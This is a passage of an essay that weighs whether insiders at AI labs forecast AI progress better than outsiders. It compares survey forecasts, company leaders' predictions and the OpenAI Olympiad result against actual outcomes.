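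Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts did better on AI because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology and AI progressed faster than the superforecasters expected. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the experts knew something the superforecasters didn't.

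Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two very simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the assumption of no change but not the trend.

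This result may not fully carry over to AI. The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH in 2021, the published trend badly misled people. Still, if a forecaster can't beat a simple extrapolation from public data, a lack of private knowledge is not the first explanation to consider.

One unresolved question concerned training costs, which labs do keep private. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence predicted that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on that post pointed out that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, who raised theirs only a little. If the higher figures prove more accurate,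 some participants will have had the right idea and abandoned it during the discussion, much as Stasser and Titus's students did.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked its readers to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. According to Epoch AI, most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction.

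Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly good:

| Benchmark | Best score at first | After o3's announcement | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
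| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 1 is the score of human experts. The result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which makes that forecast look worse than it did at first.)

The survey respondents had only public information, and on two of the five benchmarks they were almost exactly right. They were also lucky with the timing. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which was 57% of the total increase between the start of the survey and the end of 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, it accounted for 64% of the increase.

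So when the first respondent answered, OpenAI had probably already made, privately, more than half of the progress that the survey asked about on these two benchmarks. For a few weeks, an OpenAI employee who knew o3's scores had a large advantage over other forecasters. If the survey had closed before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath would probably have been much too low, and the secrecy of o3's scores would have been the obvious reason.

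The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because respondents expected too much secrecy. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents. Many thought labs would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest the model was dangerous, but the labs reported their scores. Others said the benchmark was hard but didn't check how fast scores were already rising.

Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, and staff should have had a clear advantage on these questions. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. All three ratings went up. The Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering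 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, which outsiders could hardly have predicted from benchmark trends.

Not all of this was due to secrecy. On biological risks, many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. The other way for a model to reach a high rating was to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. These respondents didn't expect that either, and they were wrong.

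The largest miss was the forecast of combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion, as their finance staff would have known.

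The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which removes about two-fifths of the error. Epoch AI's own correction uses the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected and gives $19.2 billion. Most of the error remains either way, because revenue grew by a factor of almost 4.8, much more than respondents had expected. Better access to the companies' accounts in December 2024 would not have shown them how fast revenue would grow. But they overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

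### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most ambitious of these projects is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy who answer new questions roughly every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, participants give low, middle and high estimates so that researchers can later check how confident each person was. Many also explain their reasoning.

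The panel's forecasts of AI capabilities have been poor so far. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a middle estimate of 90% or more. Todd records a score of 94% in September 2026.

Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, exceeded the panel's forecasts even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on its hardest problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. OpenAI staff may well have been able to test the model on those problems while the panel was still answering.

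The benchmark is also coarse. A reader pointed out that it contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that any model had solved. Even so, a forecast that AI would need five years to solve five problems was clearly too slow.

In spring 2026 the panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which measures AI by the length of software tasks it can complete. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert three hours. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts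 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours on 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

Private knowledge would have been very useful here, because Mythos had almost certainly finished training before the survey opened. But the experts also seem to have read the evidence they did have as pointing to a sharp slowdown in progress after 2026, which secrecy about Mythos doesn't explain. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. When the institute asked the same panel about eight hours directly, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, though medians of different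 questions don't have to fit together exactly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports an August and September 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Their median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Opinions varied widely, and a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

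Many of the people with high forecasts mentioned private information that had become public. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who thought AI was very far from producing anything serious on the problems. Navier–Stokes was solved only a few months later than the head of Google DeepMind had suggested, although OpenAI published the proof.

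These forecasts are hard to score because they partly depend on how long respondents expected mathematicians to take to check a proof. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many people with low forecasts said that this made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible. A respondent who expected an AI proof in 2026 could therefore have answered 10% for 2027.

The wording of another question caused a public dispute. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, the scenario closest to what some lab leaders predict. Readers noticed that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, which is a share of people rather than a probability. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid"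 if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, should answer 26%. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 26% of the panel to call it rapid, should give the same answer.

The institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the expected share of panelists. It defended the design by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason to include such a question, but at least one panelist has said that he misread it, and others probably did too. Critics also objected that the "slow" scenario already included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, so people who expected less had no suitable option. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how far experts disagree with lab leaders, a problem the benchmark forecasts don't have.

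### Other reasons for the errors

Several groups' predictions of FrontierMath scores show how much depends on the way people read the same public evidence. AI Digest's respondents expected 40% by the end of 2025 and were right. A crowd of only 15 people expected 66% on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), but the result was well below 52%, the lower end of their middle range. Todd, a LEAP panel member, predicted in August 2025 a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most. All of these people lacked the same private knowledge, so that lack can't explain why one group was right, another too high and a third too low.

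A forecast that extends a trend also depends on where the trend starts. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%. Scores can't go above 100%, so the trend is better measured in odds, which grew by a factor of about 34. Another nine months at the same pace gives about 90%, close to the 94% that AI reached in September 2026. But if the trend starts a few weeks later, after OpenAI announced o3 and the best score was already 24%, the same calculation gives 55%. Both forecasts use public data and a standard method. Secrecy contributed to the problem indirectly, because o3's progress became visible all at once, which made the speed of improvement hard to judge.

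Todd blames his errors mainly on doubting that AI's faster progress since 2024 would last. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would continue or return to the older, slower pace, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the two. The faster pace continued. He also says he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes using public information, and he predicted a time horizon of six hours for the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every four months from the 1.5-hour baseline. In October 2026 he thought that forecast was on track.

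Even forecasters with excellent records have underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her mid-January time-horizon forecast for 2026 already looked clearly too low by early March.

Other questions were difficult because nobody had a trend to extend. Epoch AI suggests this is one reason its respondents did worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks. The Millennium problems are an extreme case, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years and AI had solved none. Forecasters had to decide whether success on FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, meant that AI would soon solve problems that nobody had solved. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving the two kinds of problem, and gave a 7% chance of an AI solution to a Millennium problem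 by the end of 2027. An insider in 2025 would have had better data on FrontierMath but no more experience of Millennium problems.

AI Digest recruited respondents through its newsletter and on X, so they probably followed AI benchmarks much more closely than the average conference author does, which may be why they did well. Their confidence that powerful AI was near doesn't seem to explain it, since those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

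Sandkühler and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to reply to the AI Impacts surveys, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. They could compare people only on observable characteristics, and readers of AI Impacts' summary argued about whether researchers who worry about AI had replied more often. One reader thought a threefold difference implausible, because the invitation had described the survey as being about progress in AI. If worried researchers also expect faster progress, a higher response rate among them would have made the survey's dates earlier. Most of the dates tested since 2022 were too late, so this kind of selection can't explain the errors and may have hidden part of them.

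Capability forecasts since 2021 were usually too low, with a few exceptions such as those for SWE-bench Verified and those from the small Metaculus crowd. Missing information alone shouldn't make careful forecasters guess too low on average. Part of the pattern could be chance, since the same few advances made many of these forecasts wrong. But the experts who expected growth in time horizons to slow, and the forecasters who went halfway back to an older trend, were biased toward low forecasts for reasons that had little to do with what labs were hiding.

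Some people answered the AI Digest survey before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and others answered afterwards. Comparing the two groups' FrontierMath forecasts, after adjusting for differences in who responded, would directly measure how much secrecy about one lab's result affected everyone else's forecasts.

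## Forecasts by AI company staff and leaders

If private knowledge improves forecasts, people who work at frontier labs should forecast better than equally skilled outsiders. This is hard to test because the two groups also differ in other ways that could affect their forecasts. Many lab staff joined because they already expected fast progress, many own shares in their employer, and they spend their working days on the subject.

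Optimism is especially easy to mistake for knowledge. Suppose a lab engineer with no useful secrets gives every milestone an 80% chance of arriving on time, and an outsider gives each one 40%. If 70% of the milestones arrive on time, the engineer's Brier score is 0.22 and the outsider's is 0.30 (lower is better), so the engineer seems better informed. If only 30% do, the engineer scores worse, at 0.46 to the outsider's 0.22. Most capability forecasts since 2021 have been too low, which has made anyone who leaned towards fast progress look well informed.

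Two patterns would be better evidence that private knowledge improves insiders' forecasts. Their advantage would be largest on questions about their own lab that close within a few months, and would shrink for later deadlines. The same person would also forecast better with access to a lab than without it.

### Lab staff in the expert surveys

The LEAP expert panel, whose median forecasts for coding and mathematics benchmarks were far too low, includes people from the AI industry. Its organisers compared the forecasts of industry members, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, two groups at a time. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the groups' forecasts were nearly indistinguishable.

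We can learn little about insiders from this comparison, which could easily miss a real difference between lab staff and everyone else. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the number at frontier labs may be lower because Nvidia is mainly a chip company. Even all 20 would be less than 6% of the 339 experts. If all 20 had given a higher forecast than every other industry member, the industry median would have risen only to about the 68th percentile of the other members' forecasts.

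Leaders of the same companies expected much more progress than the panel did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman said artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. That May, Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030.

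Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, came closer to sampling the right people by randomly selecting research and engineering staff from the developers of the largest and best-performing models and from heavily funded AI start-ups. The final sample had 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished the survey, which took eight hours on average, so the 27 employees may not be typical of their colleagues.

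Most of the published results combine the employees and the policy researchers as "AI experts". This group's forecasts of AI capabilities differed little from the economists'. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, where "rapid" meant AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The middle half of the AI experts gave the rapid scenario between 5% and 20%, compared with about 7% to 20% for economists. On average, the public gave it 18.1%, economists 14.0% and superforecasters 12.6%.

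The AI experts differed more from economists on what rapid progress would do to the American economy. Assuming the rapid scenario, they expected annual growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, while economists expected 3.5%. They also forecast higher unemployment in 2050 (8% versus 6%) and a smaller share of economic output going to workers (40% versus 45%).

Private knowledge of AI models should affect forecasts of capabilities more than forecasts that assume the rapid scenario, because that scenario already specifies what the models can do. The differences under that scenario therefore probably come from how people think economies respond to technology. Inside knowledge could still have influenced the 27 employees' views on capabilities, but the combined figures can't show whether it did. None of the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 has resolved, so the survey can't show who was right.

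### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd compares the accuracy of several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

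That rule is very forgiving, because it counts a prediction as reasonable even if it takes up to three times as long as promised to come true. The results are also hard to compare with those of the other groups. Superforecasters on a panel give a median or a probability for a precisely worded question, while a chief executive in an interview often gives a date, without a probability, for an event that nobody has defined.

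The choice of questions also matters. Todd relies heavily on LEAP, where he made formal forecasts. Three of the outcomes fell within his stated ranges, but his forecasts for the other two were much too slow. Several of the measures he uses, such as FrontierMath and AI revenue, rose unusually fast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. However, the AI Digest respondents' forecasts for similar benchmarks were mostly close, according to Epoch AI, so the claim about "almost everyone" is too strong.

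Todd reports that AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives GPT-5.2's result as 33% on one quarter's problems. The problem set changes over time, so both could be right. Both scores are above the 23% that Todd forecast for the end of 2026.

His ranking also covers a single period, in which AI advanced quickly. Forecasters who always predict fast progress would do well in such a period but badly in a slow one. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in employment or economic output by now. Amodei's unemployment forecast extends several more years.

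### The leaders' predictions, one by one

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the leaders much worse grades. By August 2026, this public scorecard had settled five of its 12 forecasts, marking one as a hit and four as misses. Three of the misses came from AI company leaders Amodei, Altman and xAI's Elon Musk.

The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, so it probably favours extreme ones. Its deadlines are also strict, with no credit for predictions that come true a few months late. If leaders' predictions often come true late, they can fail the ledger's test but still pass Todd's.

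Its other two verdicts depend heavily on how the forecasts were graded. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google, predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and said people should stop training for the job. The ledger marked this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth was a good reason to keep training radiologists, but it doesn't test whether software could read scans better than they could.

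The one successful forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has never worked at a frontier lab. In a bet with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave it 8%. AI did win gold, so Yudkowsky's estimate was closer, though he had not said that a win was likely.

A slightly wider selection of leaders' predictions gives a more mixed record:

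| Leader and date | Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Marked as missed by AI Forecast Ledger |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2025 | His company and a group of mathematicians might solve a Millennium problem within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI published a solution after 20 months |
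| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models may reach its third safety level in 2025 | Anthropic adopted that level's safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Missed, though Anthropic passed 90% about a year late |
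| Altman, June 2025 | Systems capable of novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 | Correct, at least in mathematics |

Two of these forecasts are only that something "may" happen, so their outcomes should count little for or against the forecasters. Hassabis was wrong about his own company, the part of his forecast he should have known most about. Amodei's remark about safety levels looks most like inside knowledge. He said Anthropic's models were already approaching the third level, which covers models that could help an unskilled person make biological or chemical weapons. But Anthropic also decides when to adopt the safeguards, so he was partly predicting his own decision.

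### Amodei's prediction about code

The prediction about code is the best test in the table because it has a number, a short deadline and a subject that Amodei's own company can measure. According to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said on 10 March 2025 that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was "three to six months" away. He also said that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code".

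He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all software, he was clearly wrong. Drew reported that after six months, Anthropic's own chatbot gave the prediction an F. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) puts Google's share at 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. It also describes a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI generated or significantly helped with 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its 47% from a survey by the software company JetBrains. These surveys cover different kinds of work, and respondents may misjudge their own share, but nothing suggests that the industry as a whole has reached 90%.

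A more generous reading applies the prediction only to Anthropic. In late 2025 Amodei told Salesforce head Marc Benioff that it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of it, Amodei said "on many teams", and not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes even that. It estimates, partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI wrote about half of the code that staff merged into shared codebases, and that a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting scripts that someone runs once and throws away, it puts the company's overall share probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

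Later figures also counted different things. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months, but this was one engineer's experience and not the company's average. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%. The Decoder's article gave the same figure, but its headline said more than 90%.

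The first solid evidence that Claude was writing more than 90% of the code across Anthropic came in November, in an updated prospectus for the company's planned share sale. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the prospectus figure covers code contributions in September 2026. A company has a strong incentive to impress investors, but false statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so this figure deserves more trust than an interview remark.

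If Anthropic crossed 90% between June and September, Amodei's prediction came true there 15 to 18 months after he made it, not the three to six months he had forecast. Redwood Research interprets his prediction as a 65% chance of this happening within six months, for a Brier score of 0.42. The Redwood author had expected it to take nine to 15 months, which was closer but probably still too early.

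Amodei had access to Anthropic's internal data, had influence over how its engineers worked, and was forecasting only months ahead. If private knowledge improves any forecasts, it should have improved this one. Staff claims about the present can be unreliable too. At a conference in 2025, an Anthropic employee claimed that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Redwood's author considers plainly false. The author's better estimate came partly from other Anthropic employees, so some people at the company had more accurate information.

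The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to AI progress, even when it is reported accurately. Redwood's author guessed that engineers whose AI tools write 90% of their code might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to add code of little value. A reader disagreed and expected at least a fourfold gain, since good companies still check the quality of what they merge. Europa Press reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a forecaster who used the volume of code to measure research speed would overestimate the speedup by a factor of more than 20.

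### Two forecasts by former OpenAI staff

Former employees can publish more freely than current ones, and their forecasts may still draw on what they saw at the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, about two months after leaving OpenAI. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. He wrote that the essay relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

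Several of his forecasts have held up well. He expected more computing power and better algorithms each to roughly triple the effective computing power behind AI every year, and a later audit found this about right. Investment in AI has grown faster than he projected. He also expected big gains from letting models think for longer, three months before OpenAI released o1-preview. He may have known about OpenAI's reasoning work, but other labs were already publishing research on the idea.

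Aschenbrenner was wrong about how long labs' secrets would last. He expected open-weight models to fade as labs stopped publishing their algorithms, giving American companies a lasting advantage, but the best open-weight models have followed a few months behind. A narrow version of his claim is defensible, since the best models are still closed. But he overestimated the value of the kind of private knowledge he had worked with, perhaps because it is easier to see what one's own lab knows than what others can work out.

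His revenue forecast shows the danger of grading forecasts too early. He sketched a path for a single large company to reach about $100 billion in annualised AI revenue by 2026. In March 2026, a generous estimate for the whole industry was only about $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, and by September, according to Todd, Anthropic alone was earning around $65 billion. The forecast still looks too high, but by much less than it did in spring.

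Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, published the detailed scenario AI 2027 with several co-authors in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over AI research and quickly become superhuman. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. In the scenario, an AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70–90% of that pace, this would happen between about June 2027 and January 2028.

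The scenario underestimated AI company revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning far more. Todd also notes that the scenario showed the authors' most likely path, and that their median dates were later. They therefore expected some slippage.

The 70–90% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario. Its members know best what they meant, but they are also judging their own work. Matching the pace so far is weak evidence about the later part of the scenario, in which AI speeds up its own development much more sharply.

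OpenAI's secrets probably don't explain the scenario's accuracy. Kokotajlo had left the company a year before it came out, and at least one of his main co-authors, Eli Lifland, was an experienced forecaster who had not come from a frontier lab. Kokotajlo had also written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that many readers now consider impressively accurate, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. He is only one person, but he seems to have been good at forecasting AI before he had access to inside information.

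### Knowledge, salesmanship or power

Lab leaders may have expected fast progress because they had better information. Their internal results could have shown them early that the faster trend since 2024 was continuing, when Todd and others still thought it might end. A few months of extra data could improve a forecast several years ahead, even though nobody had seen the later models.

But Amodei's public case relied on trends that anyone could extend, as some outsiders did, rather than on secret results. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued that exponential trends that had held since 2019 would produce models as capable as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or "maybe four years". He said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident. Inside information also had limits. METR reported that both it and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret the company's internal evidence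 on AI's contribution to research. Anthropic warned investors that its measurements arrive late, so it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards.

A more cynical explanation is that leaders were selling their companies, and progress happened to be fast enough to make the pitch look like foresight. Sceptics point out that few people would rely on a cryptocurrency executive to predict the price of cryptocurrency. The last 18 months don't rule this explanation out. Suppose a well-informed leader correctly predicts fast or slow progress 80% of the time, and a salesman always predicts fast progress. When progress is fast, the salesman is more likely to have predicted it. Someone who initially thought a leader equally likely to be either should therefore lower the probability that the leader is well informed from 50% to about 44% after one correct forecast of fast progress. A slow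 period would distinguish the two much better, because the salesman would be wrong.

AI company leaders disagree widely in their forecasts, even when they have similar incentives. In December 2024, Musk thought AI would probably surpass any single human within about a year. In August 2025, Hassabis put human-level AI five to ten years away, possibly nearer five. Both run AI efforts that benefit from excitement, so the difference must come partly from judgement or temperament, not just salesmanship. Such wide disagreement also makes an average of lab leaders' views misleading.

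Leaders can also make their own forecasts come true. Amodei can encourage engineers to use Claude, and Redwood's author suspected that staff were using AI as much as possible partly to test the product and learn how to work with it. A bold forecast can also attract investment that pays for more chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of that work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). How quickly that percentage rises depends partly on how much work managers choose to hand over.

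Leaders can also delay a milestone, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining its next model. In its prospectus, the company wrote that it could soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It also said it didn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible. Such statements are partly plans, so they are much more useful for predicting what Anthropic will do than what its rivals will do.

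Leaders have limited power to make their own forecasts come true. Amodei had more influence over Anthropic's code than over almost anything else he has made predictions about, and the 90% he forecast still arrived about a year late. He has far less influence over unemployment, which depends on millions of employers, so his forecast of 10–20% unemployment, which runs until May 2030, will test his judgement better than forecasts of what he can bring about inside his own company.

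## Announcements that surprised insiders: the Mathematical Olympiad and Navier–Stokes

People at frontier labs have failed to foresee some results that were only weeks away. As Buck and Anders noted, ChatGPT's success surprised even its makers. OpenAI had already trained the much stronger GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but its staff, like everyone else, didn't know how many people would want to use a chatbot until the public had tried one.

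The quality of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, surprised staff at American labs. Secrecy explains only part of the surprise, because DeepSeek had published the main design ideas behind V3 in a May 2024 paper on V3's predecessor and had let the public try a preview of its reasoning model in November.

A lab can also surprise its own employees if compartmentalisation keeps them from seeing what their colleagues have achieved. Wider access within the company can prevent this, just as more sharing between labs can prevent surprises that come from a rival's secrets. But openness can't help if nobody knows a result until someone tries the model, as with ChatGPT's popularity.

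### The odds against an Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives top secondary-school students six problems over two days and marks each proof out of seven. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would be able to win gold by 2025 at 16% or more, while Paul Christiano put it below 8%. They had to agree on what would count. A public contest, the IMO Grand Challenge, required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a forum post about the bet, quotes Yudkowsky's objection that a forecast could fail under such a rule even though the capability existed. He based his 16% on "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". The models that reached gold in 2025 were unreleased and would not have qualified under that rule.

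Yudkowsky gave the event at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had thought the two men's views of AI progress equally good should have shifted to favouring Yudkowsky's by about two to one.

Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's Olympiad project, had been more pessimistic than either. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, his doctoral adviser, asked him to forecast AI's mathematical ability in July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The best model had reached 50% by June 2022.

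### Three researchers and a doubtful colleague

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls that his colleague Noam Brown asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win gold. Wei still thought it really unlikely to happen in 2025.

The ideas behind the winning system came together about six months before the interview, and the final stage of work took about two months. The core team was Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu, who relied on work by OpenAI's much larger training and computing teams. Earlier reasoning models had learned mostly from problems whose answers a computer could check, but an Olympiad proof can run to several pages, and someone has to judge whether the argument holds. Wei had a technique for training models on such hard-to-verify tasks. The team also let the model think for hours and ran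 several lines of reasoning in parallel.

Brown says there was a decent amount of scepticism about the technique within OpenAI, and that some people still doubted it after it began to produce strong results. About two months before the Olympiad, he offered to bet a fellow researcher that the model would win gold. The researcher said there was "really no chance" and would happily have taken two-to-one odds against it, which Brown understood as a probability below one in three. They never made the bet, because the researcher thought betting against the team would be bad for morale.

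Even the team's members had different expectations. Wei thought they had a strong chance but wasn't certain, while Hsu remembers that a month or two beforehand the model still needed to improve quite a bit. Four people at the same company who all knew about the project gave answers ranging from "really no chance" to an offer to bet on success.

The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. It worked without tools or internet access and had the same time limits as the students, two sessions of four and a half hours. Three former medallists hired by OpenAI graded each proof and agreed on every score. Only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better, according to Scientific American.

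*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the OpenAI team's posts from the day of the announcement. Brown wrote that people at a frontier lab usually know where capabilities stand "months before anyone else", but that this result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI".

Brown's remark doesn't show that OpenAI hid the project from its own staff. Some may not have heard about it, though nobody has said how many. The colleague who refused the bet had heard about it but drew the wrong conclusion. More openness inside the company would have helped only if he had also seen and believed the early results. Nobody could have known the score more than a few days in advance, because the contest problems were new.

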